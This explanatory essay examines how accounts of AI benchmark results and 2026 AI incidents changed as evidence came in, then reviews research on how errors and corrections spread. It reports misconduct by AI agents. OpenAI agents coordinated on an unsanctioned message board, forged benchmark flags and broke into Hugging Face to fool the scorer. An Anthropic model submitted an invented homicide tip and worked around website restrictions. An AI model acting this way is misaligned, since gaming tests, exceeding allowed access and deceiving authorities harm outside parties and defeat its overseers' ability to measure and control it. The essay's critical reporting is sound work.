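SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from real software projects. For each task, the model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

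In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that 82 (59.4%) were seriously flawed. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix using another name would fail.

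The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, not 59%, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble solving. Still, if all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Progress had slowed, with the best published score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a reader might have assumed the slowdown reflected a limit of the models rather than the benchmark.

The benchmark was also contaminated, which pushed scores up. Its tasks come from public code that AI companies use for training. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original human fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a feature from a later release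 of the software, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered that feature.

Flawed tests and contamination do not cancel each other out. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests that unfairly require its details, so it can outscore a model that is better at programming but has never seen the repair.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's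 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### How outsiders test models now

Independent testers have become more careful about such problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "flawed", Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. It also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines and keeps a public log of changes. According to one entry, a better harness and other upgrades raised scores significantly in February 2026. Epoch AI re-tested the main models and by default no longer shows the old results on the same graph, where the difference would have looked like a sudden jump in ability.

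In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, first checked that it could reproduce OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4. The makers of SWE-bench run current models through the same small agent program. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed this because the results were not self-reported by the AI companies. A shared program makes the ranking fairer, though it may understate the ability of a model that works better with its own company's tools.

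Companies' own launch figures can change after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available models. That is plausible, but a few points can decide which company leads. Two Stanford researchers also told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

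Epoch AI's new benchmark of Erdős problems shows how much a fixed procedure helps in comparing models. It consists of 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026, so a model trained on earlier data can't have seen a solution. Each model gets one attempt per problem and $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, or 7%, but Epoch AI reports this separately, not as a score. Only the 3% is comparable with the other models' zero, because they did not get the extra attempts.

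Even the 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the rules require a proof in Lean. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

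## How did accounts of the main AI incidents of 2026 change as evidence came in?

Outsiders can't rerun an incident as they can a benchmark test, so they depend on whoever holds the logs. The public account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face changed repeatedly over six weeks, as the two companies and outside investigators worked through their records. The first reports about Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police were right, but some later ones were wrong. CNN's report that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship still rests entirely on unnamed sources.

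### Hugging Face in July

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had entered the systems that run its live service. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes the company as saying that the intruder had accessed "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, but it suspected that language models had played a part.

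OpenAI also did not know at first who had broken into Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day the company found evidence that its own agents were the intruders, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

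The account that spread after this involved a single agent with a simple motive. OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 hacking tasks, and had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Scientific American described "an autonomous agent" that broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's hidden answers. This description was reasonable in July because OpenAI had concluded that the models were looking for solutions, and Hugging Face had called the activity evaluation cheating, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

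Hugging Face soon began to correct details. Its technical reconstruction, which Dubach dates to 27 July and Forlini to 29 July, covered about 17,600 actions by the agents. The company later revised its wording on how long the attack had lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, starting early on 9 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of those days, from 11 July until the company cut off their access on 13 July. The Washington Examiner gives six days, and OpenAI dates the main part of the attack from 8 July. The differences between these durations are not necessarily errors, because they are measured from different events.

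On 30 July Hugging Face also withdrew a suggestion that others were involved in OpenAI's test, and made clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in it. In the same edit it replaced stronger language about answer keys in the data the agents had reached, saying only that five customer datasets had names and files that suggested a connection to the benchmark.

Those five datasets were only the customer content that Hugging Face had identified, but they were easy to misread as the full extent of the break-in. The agents had also reached an internal database, passwords and keys, and private code. According to later figures from OpenAI's report, cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging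 Face found no sign that they had altered any software it distributes. "Limited" was therefore a fair word in July for the known harm to the site's users, but it gave a poor idea of how far the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems.

### What the August reports changed

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, jointly published a 91-page analysis. METR is a research group that grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test.

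People first thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood later identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of those agents had gone on to join the attack over several days. Each agent was a running copy of a model with its tools. The 700 agents came from only two models, and OpenAI named the unreleased one as the main driver of the intrusion.

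The correction to the agents' motive received less attention than the correction to the number, although it changes the story more. In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a system by producing a hidden string called a flag. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, without solving it as intended, within hours of finding one another on the message board. They did not need to steal answers, but the benchmark's automated scorer might still reject a flag that an agent had not earned. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to study this scorer and find a way to fool it.

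This explanation rests on the logs and the agents' written reasoning. Investigators can check the logs to see whether the agents already had working flags when they attacked. If they did, the July motive is wrong, whatever the agents were "thinking". The evidence for what did motivate the agents is weaker. METR read their written reasoning to find out why each had joined, and the most common reason was curiosity about the scorer. Anthropic conceded about its own July incidents that a model's statements are weak grounds for strong claims about what it believed. Still, hundreds of agents gave their reasons separately while they were working, which makes this better evidence than one model's explanation after the fact.

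OpenAI's findings help explain why the agents cheated. Some ExploitGym tasks are so hard that the experts who built the benchmark suspected they might be impossible. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst on these tasks when they also had a lot of time and computing power. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting a result by unintended means. In one case, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received full credit.

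The outside analysis has important limits. OpenAI commissioned it, supplied the material, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Several of the most embarrassing events happened outside those dates. In May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. The public has only OpenAI's account of these events. That account is unflattering, which makes it more credible, but nobody outside the company has checked it as METR and Redwood checked the attack.

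OpenAI has also not published the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or adapt, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about this. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell exactly what OpenAI told the agents to do or avoid.

In July, the public figure for the number of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face was hundreds of times too low, and errors continued after the correct number was published. On 10 October, bdnews24.com's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) said in passing that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had "collectively hacked" Hugging Face. That was the number of agents on the message board, about 70% more than the number that took part in the attack.

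### Did the agents go rogue?

Much of the July coverage used the word "rogue". The computer scientist Cal Newport collected examples, including The Hill's report that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" and an Associated Press joke that the director of *The Terminator* had warned everyone. Others replied that the agents had only done what they were told, and some critics added that calling them "rogue" takes the blame off the company.

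Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made that reply to Scientific American: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He then added that the agent's way out was "to cheat, basically". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a student who is asked to solve a problem and instead breaks into the examiner's office has not done what the examiner asked.

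Newport argues in more detail that the company was careless and the agent was not rogue. ExploitGym measures how well AI coding tools can attack systems, so any system being tested is supposed to get round restrictions and break into servers. Newport quotes the benchmark's creators, who found that agents "frequently" got in through a different weakness from the one suggested to them. Newport concludes that a model that comes up with an odd plan is behaving normally, and that the fault lies with the people who carried out its plans without supervision.

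Later evidence has supported the charge of carelessness. Newport relied on the Financial Times, which reported that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one came. A month later, OpenAI's own report added that signs in May and June had been ignored.

The rest of the argument that the AI "only did what it was told" has held up poorly. The creators' remark concerns agents that took another route into the system they had been told to attack, not agents that attacked a different company. Newport also assumed that breaking into Hugging Face was a "quirky (but rational)" way to reach the goal OpenAI had set. By August it was clear that the agents could already produce the flags and were trying to make the scorer accept ones they hadn't earned. That was a way to get a high score, but OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models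 could do the tasks, and the agents' success would have ruined the measurement.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, used a definition of "rogue" that still fits the new evidence. He called the system "definitely rogue" in the sense that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that it had developed malicious goals of its own. Hacking another company, he said, was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The prompt has not been published, so there is some doubt about whether anyone had told the agents this. But OpenAI maintains that the behaviour was unintended, and no evidence suggests that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

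No evidence supports the stronger sense of "rogue", a machine that rebels against its makers. The agents were still pursuing a score on a test that people had given them. OpenAI overstated the agents' independence in its August statement when it warned of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody directed the attack, but as Dubach points out, people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions.

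The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Going rogue*, written at the end of July, accepted nearly all of the sceptics' facts but rejected their conclusion. He was answering Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, who had told Live Science that the models did not develop their own agenda. Häggström agreed, but he compared the case to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that has the job of making paperclips and destroys everything else to make more of them. That AI never abandons its goal either, so saying that a model "didn't go rogue" in this sense doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about.

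Newport and Häggström could agree on a description that leaves out the disputed word: OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking tasks, weakened the safeguards and overlooked several warnings, and hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. They disagree about whether this is alarming. Newport thinks most people have little to fear, because a model whose design stays fixed can't develop malicious intent. Häggström thinks the danger never depended on intent. His argument is stronger, since Hugging Face lost control of a server to agents that had no malicious intent toward it.

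Häggström also criticised a Swedish robotics professor's suggestion that the affair might be a publicity stunt to show off OpenAI's models, which erred in the opposite direction from the *Terminator* jokes. The dates already made a stunt unlikely, because Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted to it. A company staging a stunt would also be very unlikely to have written to its victim in the meantime to ask about its own data.

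### Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police

The second incident began on 18 July, while OpenAI still did not know what its agents had done. Anthropic was running an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, interacted with randomly selected websites. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form with invented claims that it had information about a case and had seen someone who matched a description.

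Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on actions its models had taken on real websites, including government ones. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The US State Department told the BBC that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

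The police department confirmed in a statement that a spam filter had caught the tip and that it never reached investigators. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually nearly 12 weeks, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it.

The earliest coverage described the consequences correctly. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, reported on 9 October that the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), an Associated Press story republished three days later, mentioned the spam filter in its summary. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), on a news site for police officers, added that police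 officials had met Anthropic's representatives.

Later coverage introduced errors, most of them small. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) correctly explains under its headline that the message went to spam, but a later photo caption attributes the police statement to the police in Chicago. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* has the police calling the "rogue behavior" unacceptable, when they had used that word to describe the company's delay. The difference matters because a model's mistake during a test and a company's slowness to notice it call for different remedies.

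The least accurate version appeared on 19 October, ten days after the accurate ones. Auton AI News' *Anthropic AI Agent Filed False Murder Tip Autonomously* (2026) called the case one of the first in which an AI system had triggered "a real-world legal and emergency response" without human authorisation. There was no emergency response, and no detective read the tip. The article also said the event happened "last week", when it had happened in July. No new evidence had come out that could have misled its writers, and the police statement had been public for more than a week.

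The word "autonomously" in that article's headline is half right. No report suggests that anyone told the model to invent a witness. But Anthropic's staff had set up a process that sent a model to random live websites and let it submit forms, and a reader who doesn't know this will think the system became interested in murder on its own.

Claims that this was the first case of its kind also deserve caution. The bdnews24.com article, which draws on the BBC, calls it the first known instance of an AI system sending false information to a law-enforcement agency, but earlier cases could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic took more than two months to notice this one, and a false tip that nobody traced to an AI system would look like any other.

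The episode had minimal effect because the city's spam filter worked, so calling it harmless would be just as misleading. If the form had gone straight to a detective, someone might have spent days on a witness who did not exist, and for most of the summer Anthropic would not have known to warn them.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September CNN published an exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It reported that in the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. A syndicated copy of the article carried CNN's headline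 with "sources say" at the end.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error happened. An analyst with the military's Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and drew the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

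CNN was careful to show how many people stood behind each claim:

| Claim | CNN's unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

No named official has confirmed any of this. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a version by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, adds that Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. The account is much stronger with four sources who agree than it would be with one,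 and nothing has contradicted them, but outsiders have no document to check it against.

The phrase "almost started a war" is the least well supported part of the story, and it spread most widely. About 70 minutes after the syndicated copy appeared, Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reported that a chatbot's bad guess had nearly dragged the United States into "a shooting war with China". It also wrote that the Pentagon had declined to comment, when the Pentagon had not answered the request. That evening, Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) attributed one source's words to "insiders" and blamed a strategy of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) kept "report says" in the headline, but the summary beneath it said the military had nearly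 attacked the ship, when CNN had described a plan to board it.

Other outlets then dropped the attribution from their headlines. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) stated the near-war as fact, above a long extract in which CNN plainly attributes the phrase to one person. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* also stated it as fact. Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* was more ambiguous, since "military action" could mean either a boarding or a battle. By 2 October, the exaggerated version had appeared under CNN's own name. CNN Indonesia's headline, *Ini Bahaya AI, Nyaris Bikin AS & China Perang Gegara Laporan Palsu!* (2026), translates roughly as "This is the danger of AI: it nearly put the US and China at war over a false report!", but the article's summary mentions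 only a near-interception.

The interception would have become a war only if the Americans had gone through with the boarding, China had responded with force, and the fighting had then spread. None of this happened. CNN's reporters themselves wrote, more cautiously, that an operation against a Chinese ship "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". One precedent points to a milder outcome. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none, and the dispute ended in angry protests from China. But China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous.

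The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, published in the trade journal three days later, judged the consequences better than most newspapers did. It said that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and that the mistake could have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances. Because officials caught it in time, the article called it "merely a misuse of resources". That phrase slightly understates the mistake, because aircraft had already taken off by then.

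The headlines also simplified the cause. A chatbot got the cargo wrong, an analyst missed the error and passed the claim on in an official format, and commanders acted on it before anyone checked its source. The Straits Times blames the analyst in its summary and the chatbot in the article itself, and both accounts are partly right. Hegseth's strategy, announced in January to speed up military use of AI, may have encouraged such shortcuts, but nobody has shown that it led this analyst to take one.

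CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. Few headlines mentioned these claims. If true, they matter more than whether one boarding would have led to a war, and an inspector with access to the records could check them.

### Which early details proved least reliable

The central event in each story has held up. Agents from OpenAI did break into Hugging Face, Claude did send the police a false tip, and nobody has contradicted CNN's report about the ship. Dates and targets were also fairly reliable, since victims could get them from their own records.

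The first accounts of the Hugging Face attack were least reliable on scale and motive. Both depended on transcripts that only OpenAI held at first, and there were so many that reading them takes weeks. Anthropic also later had to revise both in its own July disclosure. In the first weeks after an incident, any count of the systems involved is best treated as a minimum, and any explanation of their behaviour as a guess.

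The first reports on Philadelphia and the ship described the consequences carefully, but later writers exaggerated them without any new evidence. The latest account is therefore not always the most accurate. For Hugging Face, the reports of late August are more reliable than anything from July, but for the false tip, the articles of 9 October are more accurate than some published ten days later.

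No one has corrected the ship story so far, but that is only weak evidence that it is accurate. Hugging Face and OpenAI corrected their own accounts because they had logs and published information from them. The US military holds any records of the ship and has not answered questions about it.

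## How do errors about AI spread, and why do corrections lag behind?

Many early accounts of AI incidents change because new evidence emerges, but that doesn't explain why some later reports of the false murder tip were less accurate than the first ones. Researchers have measured several likely causes of such errors, but mostly in health news, medical papers and political rumours, so their findings apply only partly to AI.

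### Exaggeration in press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) tested the common view that journalists are to blame for exaggerated science news. It compared journal articles with the press releases and news stories about them, using the 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and 668 news stories. It counted any claim stronger than the one in the journal article as an exaggeration.

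| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the release did | News stories, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about people from animal or cell research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggerations of their own, but far more often the exaggeration was already in the press release. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because a press officer and a reporter might independently overstate the same tempting result. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually approve a release before it goes out.

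They also found little evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage. In all three categories, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to make the news (59% against 52% for advice), a difference that could be due to chance. But the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 20 points.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study reported in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, using releases from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, their paper, reports that the link between exaggeration in releases and in news was still strong. The share of releases that overstated causal claims fell from 28% to 13% after the first study appeared. Publicity about that study may have shamed press offices into writing more carefully,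 though the fall could also be ordinary variation.

A randomised trial then tested whether improving press releases improves the news coverage. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) received 312 releases from nine British press offices just before publication. For some, chosen at random, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, or a caveat, such as a statement that an observational study can't establish cause. For the control group, they suggested a change that didn't affect the meaning, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

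The randomised result was weak. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had suggested better wording for the press release, and in 52% when they had not. Caveats appeared in 15% and 10% of stories respectively, a difference that could be chance. One reason for the weak result is that many releases in the control group were already cautious. When the researchers instead sorted the releases by their final wording, 20% of news stories included a caveat if the release had one, and practically none did otherwise. This comparison is not randomised, so careful press offices may differ in other ways. Still, a reporter on a deadline is unlikely to add a caveat about study design that the release left out. Releases with caveats did not appear to get less coverage.

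AI press releases often come from the company selling the product, and there may be no journal article to compare them with. OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, so a reporter in March 2023 had nothing to check it against. Companies also supply much of the news. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, studied AI coverage in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Those figures predate ChatGPT and are weak evidence of the mix of sources today, but they show that the dependence on companies is older than the current boom.

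The health research applies less well when a company's document is more carefully worded than the news about it. Anthropic opened its blackmail study with a note that the people in it were fictional, but some retellings still described a real engineer as being in danger, an error that better releases would not have prevented.

### Human-like language

Thais argues that much AI hype starts with researchers, partly because they describe their systems in loose, human terms. When a model scores well on a multiple-choice test, for example, they may say it "understands language", which suggests that it can do many things nobody tested. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, likened one of the company's game-playing programs to a chess-playing alien, a memorable comparison that gives reporters no information about what the program can't do.

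Thais adds that journalists may lack the technical background to describe a system correctly even when its makers were precise, and that researchers complain that their work loses nuance once it leaves the laboratory. Critics of technology also use magical and superhuman language, so a frightening article can contain the same overstatement as an advertisement. This argument rests on examples rather than counts like those of Sumner and colleagues, so it doesn't show how often human-like wording misleads readers. Plain technical wording can also mislead, by understating what a system did. For example, "the model generated a false statement" would be a weak description of GPT-4's planned excuse to the TaskRabbit worker.

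### What a chain of retellings does to a caveat

A qualification can disappear even if most writers are fairly careful. Suppose each person who retells a story works only from the previous version and has a 70% chance of keeping its main qualification. The qualification then survives two retellings 49% of the time, three 34% and four 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). For it to survive four retellings half the time, each writer would have to keep it about 84% of the time.

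The 0.7 is invented. The nearest real figure is 20%, the share of news stories that included a caveat when the press release had one. At that rate, only 4% of second retellings would still have it. But those caveats were dry sentences about study design in the body of a release. "In a simulation" is shorter and more important to the story, so writers probably keep it more often.

The calculation also assumes that nobody goes back to the original document. A writer who does has the same 70% chance of keeping the qualification whether theirs is the second retelling or the fortieth. An article published late can therefore be accurate, and its accuracy depends less on the number of days since the event than on what the writer read.

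Headlines add another step, because a sub-editor usually writes them from the reporter's text, so Adams and colleagues assessed them separately. When the press release matched the evidence, 67% of the main claims in news stories did too, but only 60% of headlines did. In the coverage of the Chinese ship, some headlines were also less careful than the text beneath them.

### One source that looks like many

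In a citation cascade, sources repeat one another until a single weak source looks like many. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the cascade behind a medical claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with a wasting disease called inclusion body myositis and damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and traced all 675 citations between them.

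Of the ten papers with relevant experimental data, four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Later authors ignored the other six papers rather than disputing them. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers did not cite one of its own papers that weakened or contradicted the claim.

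Most of the apparent support came from papers with no data on the question. Greenberg counted about 220,000 chains of supportive citations, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group. Some claims also became firmer as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim about timing led to papers that did not mention timing.

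Greenberg studied a single claim in a small specialty, so the figures can't show how common such cascades are. They show that researchers believed the claim more firmly than the data justified, not that it is false. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced statistics about irrigation's role in food production and water use through 764 and 2,926 documents respectively. It looked for citation chains ending in a document that either gave no source for the claim or did not contain it.

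The 94% figure for crashes and the TaskRabbit story both lost important qualifications in much the same way. Claims about AI are in one respect harder to trace than medical claims. Greenberg could assemble a nearly complete citation network because medical papers list their references in a searchable index, but a news article may not name the article it was rewritten from. A reader who finds the same claim on ten sites often can't tell how many reporters checked it.

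Repeating a claim makes it more persuasive, even without citations. People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they have encountered it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182 studies of this effect, with 31,184 participants. The effect may be a particular problem for debunking articles that repeat the false claim in the headline.

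### Does false news travel faster?

The best-known evidence that false news spreads faster than true news comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) analysed about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, each consisting of one original tweet and its retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers controlled for the original account's activity and follower count.

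Automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, so they did not explain the gap. The false stories were newer to the people who shared them, and they drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Novelty is a plausible reason for the gap, although the researchers did not claim to have proved it.

The sample limits the conclusions because fact-checkers choose stories that somebody doubts. The "true" group therefore consisted of rumours that turned out to be right, and left out ordinary news that nobody questioned. Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined, and got nearly the same results. That answers the worry about fact-checkers' choices, but the second sample also consisted of rumours. A smaller Facebook study, which they cite, had found that true rumours were shared more on average than false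 ones. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, reject the general claim that falsehoods spread faster, and argue that the result depends on how researchers define misinformation.

The study had no category for AI, though it found that false science stories spread faster than true ones. It is also harder to apply to AI news because few of the errors there are plain falsehoods. For example, the Kargu-2 did fly in Libya, and GPT-4 did lie to a worker. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) may be more relevant. It covers about two million tweets on 123 stories and finds that ambiguity, as well as falsehood, affects how stories reappear. An account that nobody can fully confirm or refute, like the one from Libya, never receives the decisive correction that might stop it from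 spreading.

The Twitter study later became the subject of a false story. In March 2022, the journalist Daniel Engber tweeted that the study was wrong and complained that the reanalysis "didn't get nearly as much media coverage". The tweet spread in several languages. But the reanalysis had not debunked the study. Engber had relied on a report in the journal *Science* by Kai Kupferschmidt, who had misread the reanalysis. Kupferschmidt admitted the mistake within hours, and *Science* issued a correction. Engber (2022) recounts this in *Sorry I Lied About Fake News*, and calls the episode embarrassing in The Atlantic's version, *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*. A debunking can be as novel and as satisfying to share as the claim it attacks, and this one appealed to people who worry about misinformation.

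### Whether people believe corrections

In experiments, most people who see a correction change their minds. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not completely remove the effect of false information. The remaining effect was tiny, a correlation of −0.05, where zero would mean the correction had worked perfectly. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original error.

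A well-known 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). The statistics blog Data Colada attributes the problem to averaging two different measurements.

Suppose people who never hear a false claim rate it 20 out of 100 for truth, people who hear it rate it 60, and people who hear it and then a correction rate it 30. A study that compares the corrected group with the uncorrected one will find that the correction lowered belief by 30 points, while a study that compares the corrected group with people who never heard the claim will find that the correction fell 10 points short. Both findings are right, but averaging them as +30 and −10 gives +10, which makes the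 correction look as if it barely worked when it removed 30 of the 40 points the false claim had added.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say their analysis combines several research approaches, including studies of debunking and studies of continued influence. The critics object to this mixture, and they have the better argument. The claim that corrections don't work is therefore a poor reason for a newspaper not to publish a correction.

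The effect of a correction depends a great deal on who makes it. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man from Toronto had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Among those who saw no correction in a second feed, 63.3% thought the claim was accurate. This fell to 53.2% when a third party questioned the report and to 19.0% when CBC retracted it. Seeing both messages worked less well than seeing the retraction alone, perhaps because the third party's doubts made CBC's admission less clear.

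The comparison is a little unfair to outsiders, since the third party only questioned the source, while the broadcaster admitted that its reporting had fallen short. But outside critics who doubt a company's account of its AI can often only ask questions, because they usually can't see the logs.

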